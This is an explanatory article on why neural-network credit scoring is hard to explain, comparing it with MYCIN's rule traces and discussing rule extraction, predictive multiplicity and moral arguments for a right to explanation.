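# Transparency and explanation of decisions made by deep neural networks

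## Why a neural network's decision is hard to explain

Banks, employers and public agencies use deep neural networks to score people on, for example, how likely they are to repay a loan or how well they fit a job. When the score goes against someone, that person, a regulator or the organisation's own staff may want to know how the network reached it. They want what is usually called transparency, which means making available, in usable form, what a person needs to understand and judge a system or its decision. This is difficult with a neural network even when everyone involved is willing, because nobody wrote down the grounds on which it scores people.

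A model is a trained system that turns information about a case, its inputs, into an output such as a score. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules for doing this, for instance "refuse anyone with two missed payments". Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, worked like this and could print the rules they had used. The programmer of a neural network writes only the general form of the calculation, a long series of multiplications and additions, without choosing the numbers to multiply by, which are called weights (or parameters in many papers). During training, a program runs through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit those outcomes. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 203 million records at Nubank, a Brazilian online bank. Each record paired a customer's history at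 some date with whether that customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later.

### A loan network small enough to work by hand

A hypothetical lender's neural network takes three inputs: income I and debt D, both in thousands of euros, and the number of missed payments M. It has two hidden units, which compute intermediate results between the inputs and the output. The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

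- h1 = max(0, I − 2D)
- h2 = max(0, D + 10M − 15)
- score = 2 × h1 − h2

The lender approves any application that scores 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment gets h1 = 30 − 24 = 6 and h2 = 12 + 10 − 15 = 7. The score is 12 − 7 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan. (Strictly speaking a network is "deep" only if it has more than one layer of hidden units. This one has a single layer, which is enough to show the difficulty.)

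Training sets such numbers through many small adjustments. Suppose the lender's records include an earlier customer with exactly these figures who repaid in full. The score of 5 was then too low. The last weight, the −1 in front of h2, multiplies a 7, so changing it to −0.9 would have raised the score by 0.7. The training program calculates this effect for every weight, shifts each one slightly in the direction that helps, and moves to the next record. If that customer defaulted, the program may shift the weight back. After many passes, the weights fit the records reasonably well, without anyone having formed a view about missed payments.

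The whole network consists of seven nonzero numbers and the cut-off of 10, all visible, yet it is still hard to see from them how a missed payment affects the score. For the applicant, the first missed payment lowers the score by 7 points, and a second would lower it by another 10. For someone with a debt of 3, the first has no effect because h2 stays at zero. A reader can interpret h1 as something like income to spare after debt, and h2 as something like a warning level. But these interpretations don't tell the applicant why the debt is doubled or why the warning starts at 15. The network has these values because they fitted the past records. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that a person who asks "why?" about a rejected credit application wants more than a causal account. They want a justification, meaning reasons why deciding in this way is acceptable, and the weights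 don't contain such reasons.

Now take a second network, identical except that training left the last weight at −0.2. The same applicant scores 12 − 1.4 = 10.6, and the lender approves the loan. Suppose the two networks are also equally accurate. Whenever they disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right, so if they disagree about 40 out of 1,000 past customers and each is right about 20 of those, their accuracy is identical. The decisions for those 40 people then depend on which network the lender happened to install.

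Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, cite cases in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. They also cite earlier measurements that found that the disagreement was especially pronounced near the line between yes and no, where the applicant's 10.6 lies. They repeat another group's phrase for the result, a "crisis of justifiability", meaning that a refused applicant can fairly ask why an equally good model that would have said yes was not used. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), equally good models also often yield conflicting explanations of how much each input counted.

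A lender can make the choice of model somewhat less arbitrary than in the loan example by reducing the disagreement between models. Haghighat and colleagues find the two models that disagree most, check on held-out cases which predicts worse where they disagree, and correct that one towards the real outcomes and the average of all the models. On several datasets, their methods reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed competitive. The corrected model would still be a set of fitted numbers, though, and the applicant would still have the same question about it.

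### From seven numbers to billions

A patient reader can work out at least the arithmetic of the small network. Each of its two hidden units is either at zero or above it, which makes four combinations, and within each combination the score follows one formula. With both units above zero, as for the applicant, the formula is 2I − 5D − 10M + 15. The lender could easily print all four formulas, but every added unit can double the number of combinations. Even a tiny network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

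Nubank uses its network, nuFormer, for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. nuFormer is a transformer, the design also used in today's language models. Braithwaite and colleagues trained it in two sizes, with about 24 million and 330 million weights. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a larger network, with about 7 billion weights, that screens transactions for risk on the platform of the payment company Ant International.

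The inputs change as well as the count. In the loan example, they are things a bank clerk would talk about. nuFormer has 291 inputs of that sort, such as average spending over a period or a credit bureau score, but it also takes in the customer's raw transactions, split into small pieces: whether money came in or went out, which of 21 size brackets the amount falls into, the month, the day, and fragments of the description. From these it builds its own intermediate quantities, which have no names. Many turned out to serve the same purpose as quantities that Nubank's analysts had designed by hand. The bank could drop 90% of the hand-made transaction measures that had become redundant, with no loss in performance. An analyst could once point to a measure such as "average spending", but the equivalent is now a pattern spread over millions of weights.

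Lenders accept this because it makes them money. On a standard measure, nuFormer ranked customers by risk 1.25% better than the model it replaced, which Braithwaite and colleagues put at three times the usual gain from a successful new model. Larger networks also seem to do better. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of different sizes on past credit data from the online bank Revolut. On a measure of how well a model picks out the few people who default, the network with 10 million weights beat the bank's existing model by 70%, the one with 100 million by 98%, and the one with a billion by 130%. These were offline tests on one bank's data, and size made little difference on some of the other tasks. In credit, at least, lenders have a commercial incentive to use networks that are harder to follow.

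People can have access to every parameter of a very large network and still not understand how it reaches its decisions. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro online for anyone to download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 89,000 years to read them all.

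### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot understand how it works, so the same model can be opaque to an applicant and clear to an engineer. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity that call for different remedies.

One reason is secrecy. Someone withholds information, often to protect a business, and disclosing it would solve the problem immediately. In the bank papers, for example, Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative improvements because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive. Braithwaite and colleagues call the three products that supply their transaction data A, B and C, so a Nubank customer who reads the paper can learn that source A gives the strongest signal about default, but not what source A is.

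Disclosure does not help a person who lacks the training to understand what is disclosed. The loan applicant could receive all seven weights and still not understand the decision if nobody explained what max(0, x) does. The applicant needs either an explanation in plain language or an expert to act on their behalf.

Unlike the other sources of opacity, complexity makes a network's decisions hard to explain even for experts. Nubank's data scientists have the code, the data, the weights and the skill, yet they still describe what their network learned as features "that may not be obvious to data scientists". Overcoming this opacity takes a simpler model, or research methods that can recover some of what a large one computes, because the bank could not remove it by disclosing more.

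Müller distinguishes levels of opacity by who lacks knowledge. In "shallow" opacity, the person about whom the decision is made does not know how the output came about, but the institution knows or could find out. In "standard" or "black box" opacity, the analysts do not know either. Burrell's secrecy and lack of expertise mostly fall under shallow opacity, and complexity under standard opacity. Müller's third level, "deep" opacity, concerns data, not network size. Nobody can know what future methods, or a combination with another dataset, might extract from the records a bank holds. That is a serious problem for privacy and informed consent, but it has little bearing on why a lender refused a particular loan.

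The distinction is useful when a deployer (the organisation that uses a model to make or support decisions) replies that "the system decided" and that the system is a black box. Müller notes that an institution may give this answer even when it could find out the reasons. A lender with the two-unit network above would have no excuse for it. It is worth asking whether the deployer's engineers have tried to find the reasons, and what stopped them.

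### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Discussions of the remedies use the terms transparency, which is defined above, interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its output. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give an understandable account of an output, if necessary by using a separate method that analyzes the model from outside. The two-unit network is highly interpretable, but it is not transparent if the lender keeps it secret. A network like nuFormer is hardly interpretable, but it may be explainable to some extent.

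Other authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently, so a reader has to check what each paper means by them. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish the two terms while others treat them as synonyms. Of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven called the terms interchangeable. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, warn about this confusion and add a footnote to their own chapter acknowledging that the definition of explainability they borrowed was originally a definition of interpretability.

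Definitions of transparency differ enough that a system can meet one and fail another. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of language models, calls a system transparent when its parameters are disclosed and users can observe its filters and other added parts. A lender that published its model's seven weights would pass. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that transparency should mean that people without a technical background can access and understand a system's workings, with interpretability and explainability as its two components. The same lender would fail that test. Kieser and colleagues, following an earlier taxonomy by Zachary Lipton, reverse the hierarchy by placing transparency, the disclosure of technical properties, under explainability. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision,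 transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it made a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the output means to the user. A deployer that promises "interpretability" in NIST's sense promises to tell people what a score means, but not to provide a model whose steps anyone can follow.

### What people ask to see

Someone who demands transparency from the lender may mean any of four things. NIST's account of transparency covers most of them, including design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, and who made which decision about its use.

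The first is the program code. For the loan network, this would be a few lines that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. The second network uses the same code, but a single weight differs, so one network refuses the applicant and the other approves. A request for the code would therefore have to include the weights to show how the two networks differ.

People may also want the design rationale, including why the lender uses missed payments at all, why the cut-off is 10, and who chose this network over the other, equally accurate one. Nubank's designers had to define "default", which they took to mean 65 days late at six months, and a different definition would have produced a different model. People can explain decisions like these if they kept a record of their reasons.

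Someone may instead demand the training data, the records of past loans from which the network learned its weights. If those records reflect unfair treatment of some group of customers, the network will learn that unfairness as readily as any other pattern.

The last item on the list is an explanation of why this applicant, with these figures, got a 5. The code, rationale and data apply to every applicant, so a person could study all three without learning which of this applicant's circumstances led to the refusal. The explanation is also the only item on the list that expert systems could print on request.

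## What earlier expert systems could show about their decisions

An expert system applies rules that specialists in a field have written or dictated to a programmer. Its knowledge base holds the rules, each of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, selects which rules to try on a case and stores their conclusions. Since the rules use the vocabulary of the field, the system can explain a decision by printing a rule trace, which lists the rules that led to it.

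The best-documented example is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began building in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe collected the project's main papers in a 1984 book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, along with frank accounts of what had gone wrong. From early on, the builders wanted MYCIN to explain its decisions. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) say one of their goals was to avoid a "black box", and that this was perhaps the main reason they used rules instead of relying entirely on statistics.

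### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975. According to one of them, if the patient has a bacterial infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The inference engine used backward chaining, which means that it started from the question it had to answer and worked back to the facts it needed:

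1. Take a goal, such as the identity of the organism, and fetch every rule that draws a conclusion about it.
2. Check the conditions of each rule against what is already known.
3. If a condition is still unknown, make it a new goal and return to step 1.
4. If the rules cannot settle a goal, ask the doctor.

For laboratory results, which a doctor would often have at hand, the engine prompted the doctor first and tried to deduce the result only if the doctor didn't know it. It also applied every relevant rule unless one established the answer with certainty, because most rules supplied only partial evidence.

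Davis and colleagues print parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old patient. The program asks for the patient's name, sex and age, when the symptoms began, and where the culture came from. The doctor doesn't know which organism is in the culture, but reports that it is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). After 45 questions, the program lists six organisms that may be responsible. It then asks about the severity of the illness and the patient's allergies and weight, and recommends one antibiotic against five of the organisms and another against the sixth, with doses. The doctor rejects the second drug, and the program offers a different combination.

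### Asking WHY and HOW

The doctor could answer any of these questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks, as question 15, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists the conditions of Rule 037 that already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also did not come from the hospital, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

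Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of goals and shows that the program needs the category because Rule 003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. Typing HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the question number, 11.

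The program could answer questions because it kept a record of the consultation, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each entry held a goal, the rules tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and if not, which condition had failed. The program could also use the tree to explain why something had not happened. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, Rule 033, and reported that the rule required a spherical organism while this one was a rod. A refused loan applicant asks the same kind of question when they ask why they were not approved.

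The explanation feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book, recounts that Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that an English version would give the doctor a partial justification for the program's question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. Explanation was fairly easy to add because the rules the computer executed could be mechanically translated into readable sentences about medicine.

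### A rule trace for the loan applicant

Each uncertain rule in MYCIN carried a certainty factor, a number that expressed how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty. If the conditions were uncertain, the engine multiplied the certainty of the least certain one by the rule's factor. In the session above, the weakest condition of Rule 037 is that the organism is facultative, at 0.8. The rule's factor is also 0.8, so if the doctor answers the hospital question with a definite no, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The engine did not apply a rule if the combined certainty of its conditions was 0.2 or less.

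When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the engine combined them as X + Y × (1 − X). The second rule removed a fraction Y of the doubt that remained after the first.

Suppose that the hypothetical lender had built an expert system instead of a neural network, with these rules:

- **Rule 1:** If debt is more than a third of income, there is evidence (0.6) that the applicant will not repay.
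- **Rule 2:** If the applicant has missed a payment, there is evidence (0.4) that the applicant will not repay.
- **Rule 3:** If the combined evidence that the applicant will not repay is above 0.7, refuse the loan.

The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, so both of the first two rules apply. Together they give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The trace would look like this:

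> Decision: refuse (Rule 3). The evidence that the applicant will not repay is 0.76, and the limit is 0.7.
> Rule 1 contributed 0.6, because a debt of 12 is 40% of an income of 30.
> Rule 2 contributed 0.4, because the applicant has missed one payment.
> Income, debt and missed payments come from the application form.

The applicant can check the three facts and use the rules to see that, without the missed payment, the evidence would have reached only 0.6 and the lender would have approved the loan. A manager who thinks one missed payment shouldn't count this much knows which rule to change.

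However, the numbers in such a trace look more exact than they are, and a doctor could learn little from the difference between a 0.7 and a 0.8. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes a 1979 test in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten cases after rounding every certainty factor in MYCIN to a coarser scale. When the scale had only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of likely organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three, probably because a single drug works against many organisms.

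Some factors also contained value judgments. MYCIN's rule for burn patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The trace would show only a single number that combined how likely the organism was with how bad it would be to miss it. The 0.4 in the lender's Rule 2 could likewise mix the chance of default with the lender's dislike of losses.

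The combining formula also had a weakness, because many weak rules quickly add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.3 each give 0.97, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the method's limits and favoured belief networks, a similar representation firmly based on probability theory.

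### Why a trace was not yet a good explanation

Clancey discovered how much the traces left out when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a program called GUIDON. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people mind. MYCIN contained neither the biology nor the social judgment, so it could print the rule but not justify it. A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to judge when to break it, for example when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

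A trace could also mislead readers about why a condition was in a rule. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to keep the program from asking about alcoholism in children, but a trace printed it in the same way as the alcoholism condition, which was medical evidence. The order of the questions could mislead too. A student who saw MYCIN ask about alcoholism before steroids might look for a medical reason, but the program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so often the only reason was that someone had entered one rule before the other.

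Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support knowledge is the reason behind a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structural knowledge consists of groupings, such as the common and unusual causes of a disease. Strategic knowledge is the plan for working through a problem, such as considering common causes first. He and a colleague rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which made the groupings and the plan explicit.

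Adding the reasons was hard. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or gave their reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been going through them in practice. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds, although most people are satisfied once they hear that it can blacken teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. How much to explain depends on the listener, and Wallis and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the goals or background of the person asking.

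William Swartout met the same problem with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe contains baking powder. The programmer needs the medical reasons to write the code, but the code runs without them. The program's traces also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a thyroid condition to a list of reasons, which were likely to confuse a doctor.

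Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program automatically and recorded how each piece of code came from a goal. It started from general principles of treatment and a model of the domain, which included facts such as the tendency of raised calcium to make the heart more prone to a disturbed rhythm. An automatic programmer combined these into working code step by step. When a doctor asked why the dose was going down, another part of the system looked up the relevant step in the record and explained the medical reason in English. Swartout used XPLAIN to recreate major portions of the digitalis program.

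XPLAIN's justifications were only as good as the facts and principles that people had put in. In the 1970s, Clancey's group had thought of such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) instead calls them "post-hoc" design rationales, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but do not prove the rule right. For the lender's Rule 2, the rationale might include a table of how often customers with a missed payment had defaulted and an argument that it is fair to hold one missed payment against someone, which an applicant could dispute even if they accepted the table.

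### What users wanted from an explanation

Doctors said they wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians around 1980 for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of the physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors. They rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in planning treatment scored −0.25.

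The survey does not show that doctors preferred explanations to accuracy, because its statements about accuracy set a standard of perfection that the respondents would not have expected of a human consultant either. The sample also came from the area around a single medical centre, and more than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on the subject. The survey does suggest that explanation mattered to this group because they expected to make the final decision themselves, and an explanation would help them judge whether to follow the advice.

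In a 1995 experiment, L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested which kind of explanation worked, which the survey had not done. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered a trace of its steps, a justification giving the reasons for those steps, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This fits Clancey and Swartout's finding that traces lacked the reasons behind the steps. But the sample was small, and the experiment measured acceptance, which a convincing justification could raise even when the conclusion is wrong.

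### Extracting rules from a neural network

When neural networks began to replace expert systems, researchers tried to recover the lost rules by translating trained networks into rule sets. In one approach, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1993) grouped similar weights in a network, replaced each group with its average, and rewrote each unit as a rule of the form "if at least three of these five conditions hold". Their networks had started out from rules that people had written, so the units already stood for named concepts, unlike those in an ordinary network.

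The other approach ignores the network's internal structure. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's program Trepan (1996) generated additional cases, ran the network on them, and built a decision tree that imitated the network's answers. The test of such a tree is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases the tree gets right.

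For the small loan network, someone can write down a rule set with perfect fidelity:

- If debt plus 10 for each missed payment comes to 15 or less, approve anyone whose income exceeds twice their debt by at least 5.
- If it comes to more than 15, raise the required 5 by half of the excess over 15.

The applicant's debt and missed payment add up to 22, which is 7 too high, so income has to exceed twice the debt by 8.5. The applicant's income exceeds it by only 6, so the lender refuses the loan. The rules describe the network exactly, but a loan officer would struggle to explain them to a customer.

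A much simpler rule is "approve if debt is at most a third of income". We can test how well it imitates the network on 24 imaginary applicants, one for each combination of an income of 20, 30, 40 or 50, a debt of 6 or 12, and zero, one or two missed payments. The rule agrees with the network on 22 of them, a fidelity of 92%. It approves the applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 6 and two missed payments, whom the network refuses, and it refuses the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments, whom the network approves.

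The refused applicant from the running example is among the 22 on which the simple rule and the network agree. The rule gives the correct outcome, with the explanation that the debt is too high for the income. But without the missed payment, the network would have approved the same income and debt with a score of 12. The applicant would therefore receive a short, clear explanation that omits the deciding fact, the missed payment. This can happen even when the fidelity score is high, because the score measures whether the decisions match, not whether the reasons do. Anyone who receives extracted rules should ask for their fidelity and also check whether small changes to the case change the results of the rules and the network in the same way.

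A longer rule set can reduce such errors but is harder to read. For a network with hundreds of units, an exact rule set could be far too long to use.

### Rule traces compared with neural networks

MYCIN's traces were faithful because the program printed the rules it had executed. Swartout notes that explanations produced this way always match the code. The lender could also print an exact record of every multiplication in a neural network that led to the applicant's score of 5. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, reads more like a rule trace, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that the written steps produced the answer.

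The exact record of a network lacks concepts that people chose. MYCIN's rules used concepts that doctors had chosen, such as gram stains and hospital infections, and its intermediate conclusions, such as the category of an organism, also had names. In the loan network, people chose names only for the inputs and the score. "Income to spare after debt" is a reader's guess at what the first hidden unit represents. Even guesses like this are hard to make for a network as large as nuFormer, Nubank's credit model.

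A network also lacks a rule that someone can defend or correct. If a manager at the lender objects to Rule 2, its author can argue for it or change the 0.4. In the small network, changing the last weight from −1 to −0.2 would soften the effect of missed payments, but it would also soften the effect of debt, since the second hidden unit contains both. Someone could instead reduce the 10 that multiplies missed payments, but they can find it only because the network is tiny. Even then, the only defense of the old value would be that it fitted the past records.

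Large rule bases were also hard to follow, which makes the contrast with neural networks less sharp. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules, and Clancey reports that recasting them for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them to work out what the rules were for. The rules were also less independent than they looked. In a 1976 exchange of messages, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, project members worried about a set of meningitis rules with certainty factors below 0.2, which had an effect only when several added up. Clancey objected that such a rule did not make sense on its own. Another member, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging the rest.

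This reply is stronger against the claim that people could understand a whole expert system than against the claim that a single trace was useful. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* notes that MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and that often only one rule bore on a conclusion. A doctor could therefore follow one case without understanding all 500 rules. When a rule made no sense, project members could usually ask the person who had written it, as Clancey did. This isn't possible with a neural network, because no person wrote its weights.

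## Deciding who is owed transparency, and for what reason

MYCIN's builders wrote its explanations for one kind of reader, a doctor who had to judge whether to follow the advice. More kinds of people have an interest in the decisions of a neural network that assesses loan applications. A refused applicant may want to know how to get the loan next time, or may suspect that the lender made a mistake. A regulator may want to know whether the lender should be using the network at all. A document that satisfies one can be useless to the others, so the lender has to find out who is asking and why before deciding what to disclose.

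### Justification, recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve. Justification concerns whether it is acceptable to use the model at all, for the whole population it will score. Recourse concerns what the person a decision is about could change to get a different decision next time. Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong to have it revoked, or at least reviewed, corrected or rerun.

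The loan applicant, who has one missed payment on record, scored 5 and needed 10. For recourse, the applicant needs to know about something they can change. Either paying off €1,000 of the debt or earning €2,500 more would raise the score to exactly 10. The applicant can plan with either fact, but such advice can go wrong if it treats each input as independent. An applicant who finds the €1,000 by skipping another bill would miss a second payment, which would lower the score by 10 points.

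Now suppose a clerk recorded the missed payment by mistake. With the correct figures the score is 12, and the lender should have approved the loan. Paying off €1,000 would still lead the network to approve it, but the applicant would be paying to make up for the lender's error. To contest the decision, they need to see the figures the lender used. Huang and Grote make the same point with an imaginary mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Telling her how her inputs would have had to differ reveals the error only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio. The bank would do better to ask her to confirm her record.

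Recourse requires inputs that people can change, while the grounds for contestation are often characteristics such as race or age, which they can't change and which the lender may not be allowed to consider. Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision and wants help, but someone who contests it is looking for evidence that the lender might prefer not to find. In Huang and Grote's account, this evidence only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review.

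None of this would justify the network. To justify it, the lender would need evidence that low scores predict default among customers who were not in the training data, and that the network works about equally well for different groups. It would also need reasons for counting missed payments and for choosing this network over the equally accurate one that would have approved the applicant. The burden of proof also shifts from the affected person, who has to find the error in a decision they contest, to the developer and the deployer, who have to show that the model is reliable.

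### What auditors, regulators and the public need

Few applicants could check the evidence that a network is reliable, and Huang and Grote don't expect them to. Experts test and monitor the model, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that they have done this properly. Auditors therefore need things that would be of little use to an applicant, such as test results, documentation and the ability to run the model on many cases. They also need to know what the model was trained to predict, because this can differ from what the deployer cares about. For instance, the cost of a patient's care is a poor measure of how much care the patient needs.

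A regulator looking for discrimination has to compare many decisions, since a single refusal rarely looks suspicious. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a rule of thumb that US authorities use for hiring. If one group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's, that counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer must justify its procedure. An employer that hires 20% of applicants from one group and 15% from another has a ratio of 75%. No rejected applicant could discover this ratio from an explanation of their own case, however good.

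When a government uses the model, citizens must also be able to judge the policy behind it. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* discusses a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. News media reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the government did not explain how officials were using the tool. A list of the phrases the tool weights most heavily would help a student avoid them, but the public would still not know who decided what counts as support for terrorism, or why. Pamuk argues that the public needs a "system-level justification", meaning an intelligible account of how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens, defended by standards that people have settled politically.

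Pamuk also gives a reason not to treat recourse as the main purpose of explanation. Suppose that a child protection agency's model rates a family as high-risk, and the agency tells the parents they could lower the rating by getting treatment, stopping drinking and moving to a new home. This advice gives the parents more power to keep their child, but it also gives the state more power over how they live, because they can hardly refuse and cannot check whether the advice makes sense. A justification of the system would at least give them reasons they could dispute.

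### Arguments for a moral right to explanation

It would often be good of a lender to explain a decision. A right is a stronger claim, because it obliges the lender to explain even when this is a burden. Vredenburgh's argument for such a right has five steps:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
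2. People have such an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan around them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Decision-makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

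The second step applies to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods such as jobs and credit. It is unfair to punish people under rules they had no chance of following, and Vredenburgh thinks something similar holds when an institution controls a person's prospects in other ways.

For the fourth step, she uses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. That piece of evidence was enough in his case, without an explanation. But most people don't have a lawyer in the family, and someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score is unlikely to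 know that employers use it as a doubtful stand-in for trustworthiness. To see what is wrong with the decision, they need the employer's reasons for using the score.

Under this argument, decision-makers owe people less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. A *rule-based normative explanation* gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, the lender might say that it counts missed payments because customers who had missed one defaulted more often in the past. A *rule-based causal explanation* gives the rule and what generally causes people to meet it, such as the habits that help borrowers repay. Both describe the system in general terms, without tracing how the applicant's own figures led to a 5. Vredenburgh limits the right in this way to keep the cost down, and adds that people should have free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants.

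General explanations can be enough to correct individual mistakes. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to seasonal workers who had earned nothing while claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their notices were wrong without needing an explanation of their particular case.

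This works when people are told the rule the system actually uses. Vredenburgh proposes that deployers of complex networks use the network to make decisions and explain them with a simpler model that imitates it. But an applicant who relied on the simple rule "approve if debt is at most a third of income" would pay off €2,000 when €1,000 was enough, and would have no reason to check the missed payment. Vredenburgh concedes that false explanations are useless or harmful. Where the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would prohibit systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet the systems' requirements. She allows rougher explanations for decisions that distribute benefits, provided that everyone competes on equal terms.

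*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2022) bases this right on consent. A company that uses machine learning often cannot tell people, when it asks to use their data, what it will infer from the data or how it will use the results. Their consent is therefore incomplete unless they have grounds to trust the company with later inferences and uses. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is uniquely suited to giving people those grounds, so they have a right to such explanations.

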